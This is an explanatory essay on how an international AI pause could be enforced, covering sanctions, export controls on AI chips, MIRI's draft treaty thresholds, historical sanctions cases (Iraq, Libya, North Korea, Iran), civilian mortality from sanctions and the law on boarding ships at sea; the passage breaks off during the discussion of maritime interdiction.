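# Enforcing international technology agreements by sanctions and blockade: escalation and the act-of-war question

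## How agreements between states are enforced

An AI pause is an agreed halt or cap on the development of more capable artificial intelligence, usually through a limit on the computation used to train a new system. Researchers have drafted treaties for one. As with older agreements on nuclear weapons, poison gas and trade, governments would have to decide how to respond when a state refuses to join, or joins and then violates the agreement. They can complain, halt exports, freeze money, stop ships, close ports or bomb the site involved. Most of these measures also do some harm to the state that uses them, and the more forceful ones can start the war that the agreement was meant to make less likely.

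### Who does the enforcing

Within a country, bailiffs and police can enforce a court's judgment against someone who breaks a contract. Enforcement between states is much weaker. The International Court of Justice in The Hague can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can only turn to the UN Security Council. Inspectorates have similar limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can count nuclear material and publish its findings, and its board can report a cheating government to the Security Council, but the agency cannot make that government stop.

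Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order every UN member to cut trade and financial ties with a state (Article 41 of the UN Charter) or authorise force, including a blockade (Article 42). Its orders bind even states that never signed the treaty in question, which the treaty itself cannot do. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any one of Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can veto it. In October 2006 the five agreed, and the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, and the panel shut down the next month.

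The UN Security Council veto is a worse problem for enforcing an AI agreement than it was for enforcement against North Korea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to ban superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks), published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the United States and China as leading the world in AI "by a substantial margin", and each of them can veto any resolution against itself.

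States therefore have to enforce agreements themselves. Their easiest tool is reciprocity, which means that if one side stops complying, the other stops too. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits this after a serious ("material") breach, and it works tolerably well in trade, where a government that shuts out foreign goods soon faces complaints from its own exporters. In arms control, however, reciprocity removes the limits that the treaty was meant to impose. The United States accused Russia of building a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty forbade, and left the treaty in response in 2019, after which neither country was bound by it. In an AI pause, reciprocity would mean that everybody goes back to training larger systems. The threat of that might deter a government that fears a race more than it hopes to win one, but carrying it out would end the pause.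 People who draft such agreements therefore look for ways to put pressure on the violator while the other parties keep complying.

### Detection, denial and punishment

Enforcement covers three tasks, which are detecting a breach, denying the violator the means to continue, and punishing it until it yields. A measure that is good at one task can be useless for another, and a fair amount of the argument about whether sanctions work comes from confusing the three.

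Detection means finding a breach and proving it to governments that are reluctant to acknowledge it. Satellite pictures, inspections, customs records, informers and spies can all help, though evidence that a spy agency will not publish tends to persuade few allies. In the United States, the law requires the Committee on Foreign Investment (CFIUS), which vets foreign purchases of American companies, to make its agreements effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by an author whose team negotiated such agreements, applies that test to AI. Two of the requirements, verifiable and monitorable, concern detection. CFIUS deals with companies that its own government can take to court, and the problem is harder between rival states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026),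 the head of the AI company Anthropic, says democratic governments should attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and the only difficulty he attaches to that step is verifying compliance.

Denial means preventing a violator from getting what it needs to break the agreement. It can succeed even if the government remains determined to build a bomb or train a model, as long as the centrifuges or chips never arrive. When it fails, the usual causes are smuggling, stockpiles from before the cut-off, and domestically made substitutes.

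Punishment works only if the target chooses to comply. Its leaders weigh the harm imposed by the enforcing states against what they would lose by giving in. If they think the forbidden technology will decide their country's survival, no amount of harm may be enough to persuade them. The enforcing states must also convince the target that the punishment will end when it complies, because a government that expects to suffer either way has no reason to yield.

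A single measure can serve as both denial and punishment. A ban on selling chips to a state denies it computing power and also hurts its economy, and the denial can work very well even if the state's leaders do not change course. The choice of measure also depends on breakout time, which is the time a state needs, once it decides to break an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. A large training run takes weeks or months once the chips are in place. If the violation is detected late, a punishment that needs years to take effect will come after the run has finished, leaving only denial or force.

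### From protest to strikes

The measures below run roughly from mild to severe.

- A protest is a formal complaint, in private or before a body such as the UN, that a state has broken its obligations.
- An export control is a licensing rule or ban on selling particular goods or knowledge abroad.
- Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a government places on a state, firm or person to change its behaviour or deny it resources.
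- A trade cut-off, or embargo, is a ban on some or all trade with a state.
- Interdiction is the stopping, searching, diverting or seizing of a ship or cargo on its way.
- A quarantine is a selective naval stoppage by a state that wishes to avoid the word blockade, and the term has no settled legal meaning.
- A blockade is a declared naval operation that stops ships of all nations from entering or leaving an enemy's ports or coast.
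- Sabotage is the covert disabling of equipment, by agents on the spot or through computer networks.
- A strike is an open attack on a particular site with missiles, aircraft or other armed force.

Governments do not have to take the steps on this list in order. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without any UN sanctions or blockade beforehand. Sabotage is hard to place on the list because a victim may take months to notice it and may never prove who did it.

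The biggest change comes between the trade cut-off and interdiction. Until then, a government mostly gives orders to its own exporters, banks and customs officers. The target can retaliate, but there is no armed confrontation. In an interdiction, armed sailors board a ship that, on the high seas, is normally subject only to the authority of its flag state (the state where it is registered). The enforcing government cannot control whether the crew or a nearby escort resists. The law makes a similar distinction. Very roughly, it treats blockades and strikes as uses of force but not refusals to trade, and lawyers disagree about much of what lies between.

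Export controls on AI chips already exist without a treaty. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own, and that they were "probably many years behind". He was defending his own government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution, but his explanation for the low orders illustrates a standard drawback of denying technology to a country, which is that it gives the country a reason to develop substitutes.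 China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. The two governments took these steps in a week when they were on unusually cordial terms.

### Parties and non-parties

States bound by an agreement are called parties, and all others are non-parties. If a state trains a very large AI model, other states' legal basis for responding depends on whether that state is a party.

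When a party violates an agreement, the other parties can use whatever dispute procedure the treaty contains, suspend their own obligations towards the violator, and take countermeasures. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would normally be unlawful but is allowed in response to another state's breach, such as suspending landing rights that an air-services treaty guarantees. Enforcement is also politically easier than against a state that never joined, because the violator signed the text, probably enjoyed some benefits from it, and may already have let in inspectors, who can compare their earlier records with what they find now.

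Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, so a non-party that trains the model does not breach the pause. Other states may still refuse to trade with it, since in general no state has to sell chips to another, though particular trade agreements can complicate this. They cannot use countermeasures, because there is no breach. To go further, they need an order from the Security Council or a claim of self-defence, which under Article 51 of the UN Charter presupposes an armed attack. A data centre does not appear to be one. A treaty's members can authorise one another to act against outsiders, as MIRI's draft does, but they cannot remove the outsiders' rights. Detection is also harder, because a state outside the agreement has declared no inventory and admits no inspectors.

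The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has faced non-compliance by a member, refusal to join, and withdrawal. Iran is a party, but the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance in 2005, and the Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. India never joined. It tested weapons in 1974 and 1998, faced sanctions from the United States and others, and in 2008 obtained an exemption from the group of countries that control nuclear exports. North Korea was a party until it announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The right to withdraw is a weakness in most arms-control treaties because a state can acquire technology as a member and use it after leaving. MIRI's draft tries to reduce this weakness by requiring twelve months' notice, during which the other states may remove the departing state's capacity to build superintelligence. This would require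 the departing state's cooperation, which it may be unwilling to give.

States can also pressure outsiders by giving them a reason to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with non-parties, so countries that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Every UN member eventually joined. The availability of cheap substitutes for the chemicals surely helped, and advanced AI has no such substitute.

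### What an AI pause would limit

Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time. A common measure of the computation involved is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. More computation has generally meant a more capable model, so a cap on FLOP roughly limits capability.

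MIRI's draft would require monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit training above 10^24, with a tighter limit of 10^23 for post-training (further training of an already trained model). MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A pause on these terms would therefore stop the next generation of models and also forbid repeating training runs that companies completed years ago.

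Outsiders cannot see how many operations (FLOP) a computation uses, and people can copy software at no cost. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that few firms can make. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to do so. Inspectors or customs services can monitor a supply chain with so few firms. Because these firms are in the United States and friendly states, those states can try to deny chips to others, and no other group of states has comparable control over the supply.

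The draft therefore limits hardware as well as FLOP. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip) would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a real run achieves 40 per cent of that, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A cheat could train faster by linking many clusters that are each below the hardware limit, so the draft also restricts research into decentralised training.

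A fixed FLOP limit allows more capable systems each year because better algorithms get the same capability out of less computation. MIRI proposes letting a technical body revise the thresholds and restricting some research on algorithms and chips. Research is much harder to police than hardware, partly because a blockade can't intercept ideas.

### The political position in late 2026

As of 4 December 2026 no binding international agreement halts or caps AI development. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who agreed. By "pacing" Amodei does not mean halting. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation with speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator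 Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, but the bill, which Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, would be domestic law and would not bind other states. The White House accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and uses "believe" and "should" where a binding contract would use "shall". Governments have mostly just talked to each other. In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026) covers in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent expected the dialogue to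 cover methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side announced a limit on training or chips, or any penalty for breaking their agreements.

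## Sanctions and trade cut-offs: how they work and how often they succeed

Governments often turn to sanctions when complaints have failed, because they can impose them by decree, without sending anyone to fight. Researchers have argued for decades about whether sanctions work, and published estimates of how often they succeed range from about 4 to 56 per cent. Most of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count as a sanction and as a success.

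### From an order to a loss

In the United States, the president declares an emergency and the Treasury publishes a list of people, firms and banks that Americans may not deal with. In the European Union, all member governments must agree to sanctions, and each then enforces them at home. When the Security Council orders sanctions, each UN member has to write them into its own law, and some do so late or hardly at all.

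Private companies then carry out most of the enforcement. Banks check the names on each payment against the list and block the matches. Suppliers have to ask who will use their goods, and insurers withdraw cover from ships that carry forbidden cargo. They comply because the penalties are severe. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. American prosecutors could reach a French bank because international payments in dollars usually pass through banks in the United States. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, write that the wide use of the dollar and the euro amplifies American sanctions and, to a lesser extent, European ones. The United States also uses secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign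 firms with the loss of American business if they trade with the target, even when no American is involved in the deal.

Many banks refuse even business that sanctions permit, because the fee on a shipment of medicine is small compared with the possible fine. This is called overcompliance, and it accounts for some of the harm sanctions cause civilians.

The loss still has to affect someone who can change the policy. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) describes two ways this can happen. The government may decide that the issue is not worth the loss, or the public may press the government to concede or overthrow it. Targeted or "smart" sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans on named people, are meant to hurt the regime's powerful supporters, who then press the government, while most of the public suffers little (Drezner 2011).

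Pape doubts that economic pressure works reliably. Nationalism makes people willing to endure considerable hardship rather than give in to foreigners. Even an unpopular ruling group can often protect itself and its supporters by shifting the burden onto opponents or people with no political voice. For example, a government that issues import licences can make sure the army gets fuel before hospitals do.

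Targets also reduce the loss itself. They evade sanctions by buying through front companies, relabelling cargo and selling at a discount to customers who ask few questions. They substitute by finding lawful suppliers elsewhere or making the goods at home, as Chinese firms are trying to do with AI chips. Both cost money. If a country still sells 60 per cent of its usual oil but at a 20 per cent discount, it keeps only 48 per cent of its revenue. The volume of continuing trade therefore overstates how much of the damage the country has escaped.

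A government that tightens sanctions gradually gives the target time to make these arrangements. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the most widely used study of the subject, advises imposing sanctions at full strength from the start. In 1988 the Reagan administration instead added sanctions piecemeal to force out Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, and then granted exemptions to spare the Panamanian economy. Noriega stayed in power, and American troops invaded in 1989.

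### When a target yields

The target's choice can be written as a simple condition. Its leaders yield when

(1 − q) × c × T > V + k

Here c is the yearly cost of the sanctions if nobody evaded them, q is the share of that cost the target avoids through evasion and substitution, and T is the number of years the leaders expect the sanctions to last. On the right, V is the value the leaders place on the forbidden programme, and k is the political damage they would suffer by yielding.

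Suppose, with invented numbers, that V = 100, k = 20, c = 30 and q = 0.4. The leaders lose 0.6 × 30 = 18 for each year of sanctions and 100 + 20 = 120 if they yield. Since 120 ÷ 18 is about 6.7, they yield if they expect the sanctions to last more than about 6.7 years. If they can avoid 70 per cent of the loss from sanctions instead of 40, this threshold doubles to about 13.3 years.

T is how long the leaders expect the sanctions to last, so they don't have to suffer for 6.7 years before they give in. If they are sure on the first day that the sanctions will last a decade, they should yield then. Losses already suffered are no reason to yield, because yielding won't recover them. A target that refuses at the start will go on refusing until the cost rises, the other side shows more stamina than expected, a new leader cares less about the programme, or somebody offers a better deal. This is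 a large part of why sanctions that have lasted twenty years look so ineffective.

The sum above does not discount future losses, but few politicians give a loss ten years away the same weight as a loss today. If leaders discount future losses by 10 per cent a year, the sanctions have to last about 11.5 years. At 15 per cent, even a permanent loss of 18 a year is equivalent to a loss of only 120 today, so the condition never holds.

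It also assumes that the sanctions will end if the target complies. If the leaders think there is only an even chance of that, yielding saves them 9 a year on average, and they again need to expect the sanctions to last more than 13.3 years before they would yield. In this example, convincing them that the sanctions will end therefore has the same effect as doubling the economic damage. An offer of aid or trade worth 30 to the leaders also helps, because it reduces their loss from yielding from 120 to 90 and, if they are certain of relief, the required time to five years.

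The political cost k depends partly on which country is making the demand. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models both sides as looking ahead to their next dispute. A government that expects many more disputes with the same opponent has reason to fear that conceding now will invite further demands. Consistent with this, Hufbauer and colleagues rated 46 per cent of cases as successes when the two countries had previously been on cordial terms, and 19 per cent when they had been antagonists. In seven of the nine successes against antagonists, the sanctioning side also used or threatened force.

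Nobody can measure V or k with much confidence, so the condition can't be used to predict a particular case. All the quantities are gains and losses to the leaders, who may be barely affected by a loss that ruins the country. The condition applies to punishment, not denial, and it leaves out a third choice, fighting, which Japan took in 1941.

### Counting the successes

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They split up cases with several targets, goals or phases, which gave 204 observations in total. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, and 70 of the 204 observations (34 per cent) reached it. This standard is fairly generous, since by their own account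 a 9 means that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that was partly realised.

Success depended heavily on the demand. Sanctions succeeded in 22 of 43 cases with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, but in only 19 of 62 cases where the aim was to weaken a country's military potential or force another major policy change. The cost to the target also mattered. It averaged 3.3 per cent of national income in the successes and 1.6 per cent in the failures, excluding Iraq, where the cost was high enough to distort the average. Sanctions succeeded in 28 per cent of cases against autocracies and 47 per cent of cases against democracies.

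The percentages make these patterns look stronger than they are. Hufbauer and colleagues say that several factors they believe to be important were not statistically significant in their regressions. Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, warns in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the data are qualitative, the cases differ greatly, the models leave out a lot, and generalising from them is difficult.

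Pape reviewed the earlier edition of the same study, published in 1990, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted five. Of the other 35, he argued that direct or indirect force had settled 18, found no evidence in eight that the target had made the concession, rejected six as not economic sanctions by his definition, and judged three indeterminate. He counts only attempts to change a government's political behaviour by lowering its country's economic welfare. This excludes trade disputes and attempts to weaken an enemy's military production, which he calls economic warfare.

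The main disagreement is over the 18 cases that involved force. Hufbauer and colleagues ask whether sanctions contributed to the result, while Pape asks whether they achieved it on their own. The two sides disagree less about ambitious demands than their totals suggest, because Hufbauer and colleagues also say that sanctions are seldom enough to achieve such goals without force or the threat of it. The political scientist David Baldwin considers whether the two sides are simply talking about different things. He had earlier argued that a sanction is already a partial success if it harms a target that refuses to comply. Pape rejects this standard because no sanction could then fail. I think Pape's question is the one that matters for anyone hoping to enforce an agreement without a war. His answer is discouraging, though it covers only sanctions that governments imposed, not those they only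 threatened.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, compiled a much broader set of 1,412 cases by searching news archives for threats as well as sanctions. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of these cases and only threatened them in 567. The success rate depends on whether negotiated settlements count as successes and on how one treats the 388 cases that were still going on or had no known outcome.

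| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Successes | Rate without unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204, from 1914 to 2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a contribution from sanctions | 70 (34%) | – |
| Pape | 115, from 1914 to 1990 | Target concedes to sanctions without force | 5 (4%) | – |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412, from 1945 to 2005 | Target gives in, partly or fully | 384 (27%) | 37.5% |
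| Morgan and colleagues | The same | The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 (41%) | 56.3% |

The 56 per cent figure is a poor guide to weapons disputes. Trade disputes make up 48 per cent of the cases, and a government that lowers a tariff under pressure gives up much less than one that dismantles a bomb programme. Even the non-trade cases include 71 threats the United States made between 2000 and 2005 to get other countries to sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court.

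The studies also disagree about whether sanctions work better when several states cooperate. Morgan and colleagues found success in 51 per cent of cases with several sanctioning states and 31 per cent of those with one. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, reports that repeated statistical tests had shown either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. This may be partly because governments build coalitions mostly when the demand is hard. Hufbauer and colleagues found that cooperation made little visible difference for modest demands, but for major ones, such as the surrender of territory, it was far more common in successes than in failures.

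### Threats that never become sanctions

If a target's leaders know that the condition above holds, they have no reason to wait for the sanctions and can avoid them by conceding when threatened. The sanctions that governments impose then fall mostly on targets that have already decided to bear them or have misjudged how bad they will be. Because of this selection effect, a success rate calculated from imposed sanctions alone understates what the policy achieves. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, predicted from this that most successful coercion should end at the threat.

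Morgan and colleagues' figures give this some support, but less than one might expect. Of their 576 successes, 262 came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began. If unknown outcomes count as failures, about 46 per cent of the cases that stopped at a threat succeeded, compared with 37 per cent of those that went on to sanctions. Threats therefore do better, but many targets yield only after sanctions begin, presumably because they did not believe the threat or underestimated the cost.

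Nicholas Miller applies the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). From the late 1970s, American laws made it credible that a country seeking the bomb would face sanctions. Miller finds that sanctions have been ineffective at stopping programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller also found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. The best-known sanctions are those against the countries that went ahead anyway, which tended to have less to lose.

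In the same period, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also gained most of its members, and supplier countries began to coordinate their nuclear export controls. The link with dependence on the United States is the better evidence for Miller, because a general change in attitudes would not obviously produce it. But the American policy threatened military as well as economic support. South Korea and Taiwan, which both abandoned their nuclear weapons programmes, relied on the United States for their defence and may have feared losing that protection far more than losing trade.

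The finding still fits the condition. A state that has not begun a programme has no laboratories to close, no scientists to dismiss and no public promise to take back, so both V and k are likely to be lower than ten years later.

### Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran

The four cases below all concern weapons programmes that already existed, so on Miller's argument they should be among the hardest.

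| Target | Main demand | Main measures | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Leave Kuwait; from 1991, give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles | UN ban on nearly all trade; limited oil sales to buy food and medicine from 1996 | August 1990 to May 2003 | War drove Iraq out of Kuwait; it disarmed but did not convince the United States, which invaded |
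| Libya | Hand over bombing suspects; give up weapons programmes | US trade ban from 1986; UN ban on flights, arms and some oil equipment from 1992–93 | UN: 1992 to 2003, suspended from 1999; US: most lifted in 2004 | Handed over the suspects in 1999 and gave up the programmes in December 2003 |
| North Korea | Abandon nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles | UN arms and luxury-goods bans; from 2016–17, bans on most exports and a cap on oil imports | Since October 2006 | Six nuclear tests by 2017; it keeps the weapons |
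| Iran | Suspend uranium enrichment; from 2015, keep it within limits | UN sanctions from 2006; US and EU bank and oil sanctions, chiefly from 2010–12 | 2006 to January 2016; US again from 2018; UN again from September 2025 | Accepted limits in 2015; exceeded them from 2019, after the United States left the deal |

Iraq faced the heaviest sanctions of the four. It depended on oil exports, which left through a few pipelines and ports that its neighbours and foreign navies could close, so at first it could do little to evade the sanctions. Pape records that Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait, although it might take one to two years. The American-led coalition attacked the following month, so their prediction was never tested.

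After the war the Security Council made lifting the sanctions conditional on Iraq's disarmament. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of the chemical weapons Iraq declared. Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, hid the records and obstructed the inspectors for years. The American team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The sanctions and inspections together worked well as denial, because they kept Iraq short of money and parts for twelve years, but they worked badly as punishment, partly because Iraq had little prospect of relief. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, rejected the view that complying on weapons should be enough to end the sanctions. The next year, removing Saddam became official American policy. Saddam had little to gain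 from proving he had disarmed, and he also wanted Iran to think he might not have.

Of the four cases, Libya gives advocates of sanctions the most support. Muammar Gaddafi surrendered two men suspected of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and later gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Hufbauer and colleagues treat the promise to lift sanctions as an important inducement in both decisions. But the nuclear programme was worth fairly little at the time, because Libya had bought centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and a weapon design on the black market but had not enriched any uranium with the centrifuges. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the sanctions from the effect of force. Gaddafi's secret talks with Britain and the United States began around the time of the invasion of Iraq, and the Americans and their partners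 seized a shipload of his centrifuge parts before he announced the decision.

The aftermath of Libya's deal made North Korea a harder case. When NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. North Korea's leaders regard nuclear weapons as protection against the same fate, so V is very large. Evasion is also easier than it was for Iraq, because over nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade is with China, which does not want its neighbour to collapse. Hufbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that the United States had little left to threaten, because its long-standing sanctions had already cut off almost all commerce with North Korea.

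China enforced much of the 2016–17 UN sanctions package for a while, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90% in 2018. In February 2019, when North Korea had already tested six nuclear bombs, Kim Jong Un offered to close the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the Security Council lifted most of those sanctions. President Trump wanted more and refused. The offer suggests that the sanctions were hurting North Korea, and that Kim would trade only part of the nuclear programme for relief.

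The sanctions that mattered in Iran came late. The first UN measures, in December 2006, mostly covered nuclear and missile goods. In 2012 the United States began to penalise foreign banks that handled Iranian oil payments, and the EU stopped buying the oil. Exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than one million by 2013. That year Iranians elected a president who had promised to get sanctions lifted, and in July 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) describes the financial sanctions of these years as a success, and they were, but they achieved less than the Security Council had originally demanded. It had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, which Iran never did, and the governments negotiating with Iran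 stopped insisting on it.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, though inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. According to a review published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, this shows how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a predecessor from the other party. Any government offered sanctions relief by Washington now has to allow for that. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. The renewed sanctions badly damaged Iran's economy, but even severe damage achieves little if the target does not expect compliance to end it.

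Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the nuclear deal's "snapback" clause, which restores the old UN sanctions after thirty days unless the Security Council votes to keep them off. Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* dates their return to 28 September 2025 and calls it a Security Council decision, although the clause restores them without one. Russia and China, both large trading partners of Iran, denied that the sanctions were valid and had no intention of enforcing them. A blockade followed in 2026.

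### What civilians pay

Concern about the harm sanctions do to civilians grew out of the sanctions on Iraq. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government suggested that child mortality had more than doubled in most of the country, and people widely quoted a figure of half a million dead children. Later surveys found no such rise, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had manipulated the data. Iraqis did suffer severe shortages, but the figure of half a million is probably false. It had already helped persuade governments to move from general trade bans towards targeted measures.

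Rodríguez and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Global Health*, compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, with and without sanctions by the United States, the EU or the UN. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide trends, and factors such as income, schooling, democracy and war. They also reweighted the countries without sanctions so that as a group they resembled the sanctioned countries. Sanctions were associated with death rates about 9 per cent higher among children under five and about 2 per cent higher among people aged 60 to 80.

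They calculated from such estimates that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European ones without parallel UN sanctions, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95 per cent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). The central estimate is about 3.6 per cent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries and more than five times the yearly number of battle deaths in the same period.

Governments may impose sanctions on countries where conditions are already worsening, so Rodríguez and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They found no significant difference in death rates in the years just before sanctions began. The gap then grew, for infants from about 6 per cent in the first three years to more than 10 per cent after the sixth. They also predicted which countries would face unilateral sanctions from how far their votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those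 of the United States and Europe, assuming that voting patterns do not themselves affect health. The results held up for newborns and infants but were less consistent at other ages. The assumption is open to question, since a government hostile to the West may also run its economy badly, though most of the estimates remained significant after controls for trade and economic policy.

I think the study is good evidence that sanctions kill people, but the exact total is much less certain. The main analysis records a sanction as present or absent, so a narrow measure counts the same as a near-total embargo, and the total applies an average effect to very different countries. Many of the child death rates are estimates from surveys and censuses. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank that Weisbrot co-founded, funded the work, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness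 in litigation involving Venezuela.

The study found no statistically significant effect for UN sanctions, perhaps because the Security Council has tried harder to spare civilians. Rodríguez and colleagues stress that this does not show UN sanctions are harmless. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026), however, cites an earlier estimate that they shorten life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years on average.

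Majdzadeh writes about Iran, where national life expectancy shows no clear break despite decades of sanctions, but the Al Jazeera article says that the sanctions before 2015 shattered the country's health system. Both could be partly right. Majdzadeh reports that a twenty-year study of 28 indicators in Iran found no clear and stable effect on many major causes of death, but did find recurring problems with the supply and price of medicine and with keeping patients in treatment. Mortality figures don't capture hardships such as a family selling its car to pay for cancer drugs. Majdzadeh wants health agencies to watch for shortages, delayed orders and refused payments, because by the time life expectancy falls it is too late to help.

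Cutting off aid, which Rodríguez and colleagues do not count as a sanction, can also be deadly. In poor countries, aid sanctions lasting five years or more can undo 64 per cent of the progress in reducing deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, according to Stanford Global Health (2025).

Most of the people who die from sanctions have no influence over the policy in dispute. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that children under five account for about half of the deaths since 1970. Sanctions normally exempt food and medicine, but an exemption doesn't help a hospital much if its supplier can't find a bank willing to take the payment.

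## Searching and seizing ships without a blockade

If a seller and a shipowner are willing to ignore sanctions, a government can prevent the delivery only by stopping the ship. A blockade is a measure of war, and without one a navy needs a legal ground for each ship it stops.

### Who has authority over a ship

On the high seas, generally only the flag state may board a ship, search it or arrest its crew. This rule is in Article 92 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States never ratified but largely accepts as custom that binds every state. Just Security's *Maritime Law Enforcement on the High Seas* explains that no state has territory on the high seas, so without a flag state it would be unclear who had authority over what happens on board. Under this rule, a French warship may not board a Liberian freighter merely because France suspects it of carrying missile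 parts.

For the purpose of searching and seizing ships, the high seas begin 12 nautical miles from the coast, where the territorial sea ends. Coastal states have some customs powers out to 24 miles and control fishing and drilling out to 200, but neither power gives them authority over cargo that is only passing through.

The simplest way to board a foreign ship lawfully is to ask for consent from its flag state, the country where it is registered. Many owners register their ships in countries with which they have little other connection, such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. These three registers hold more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, so their governments can permit searches of much of the world's shipping. According to an analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, such states commonly agree to boardings because they have no real connection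 with the ships.

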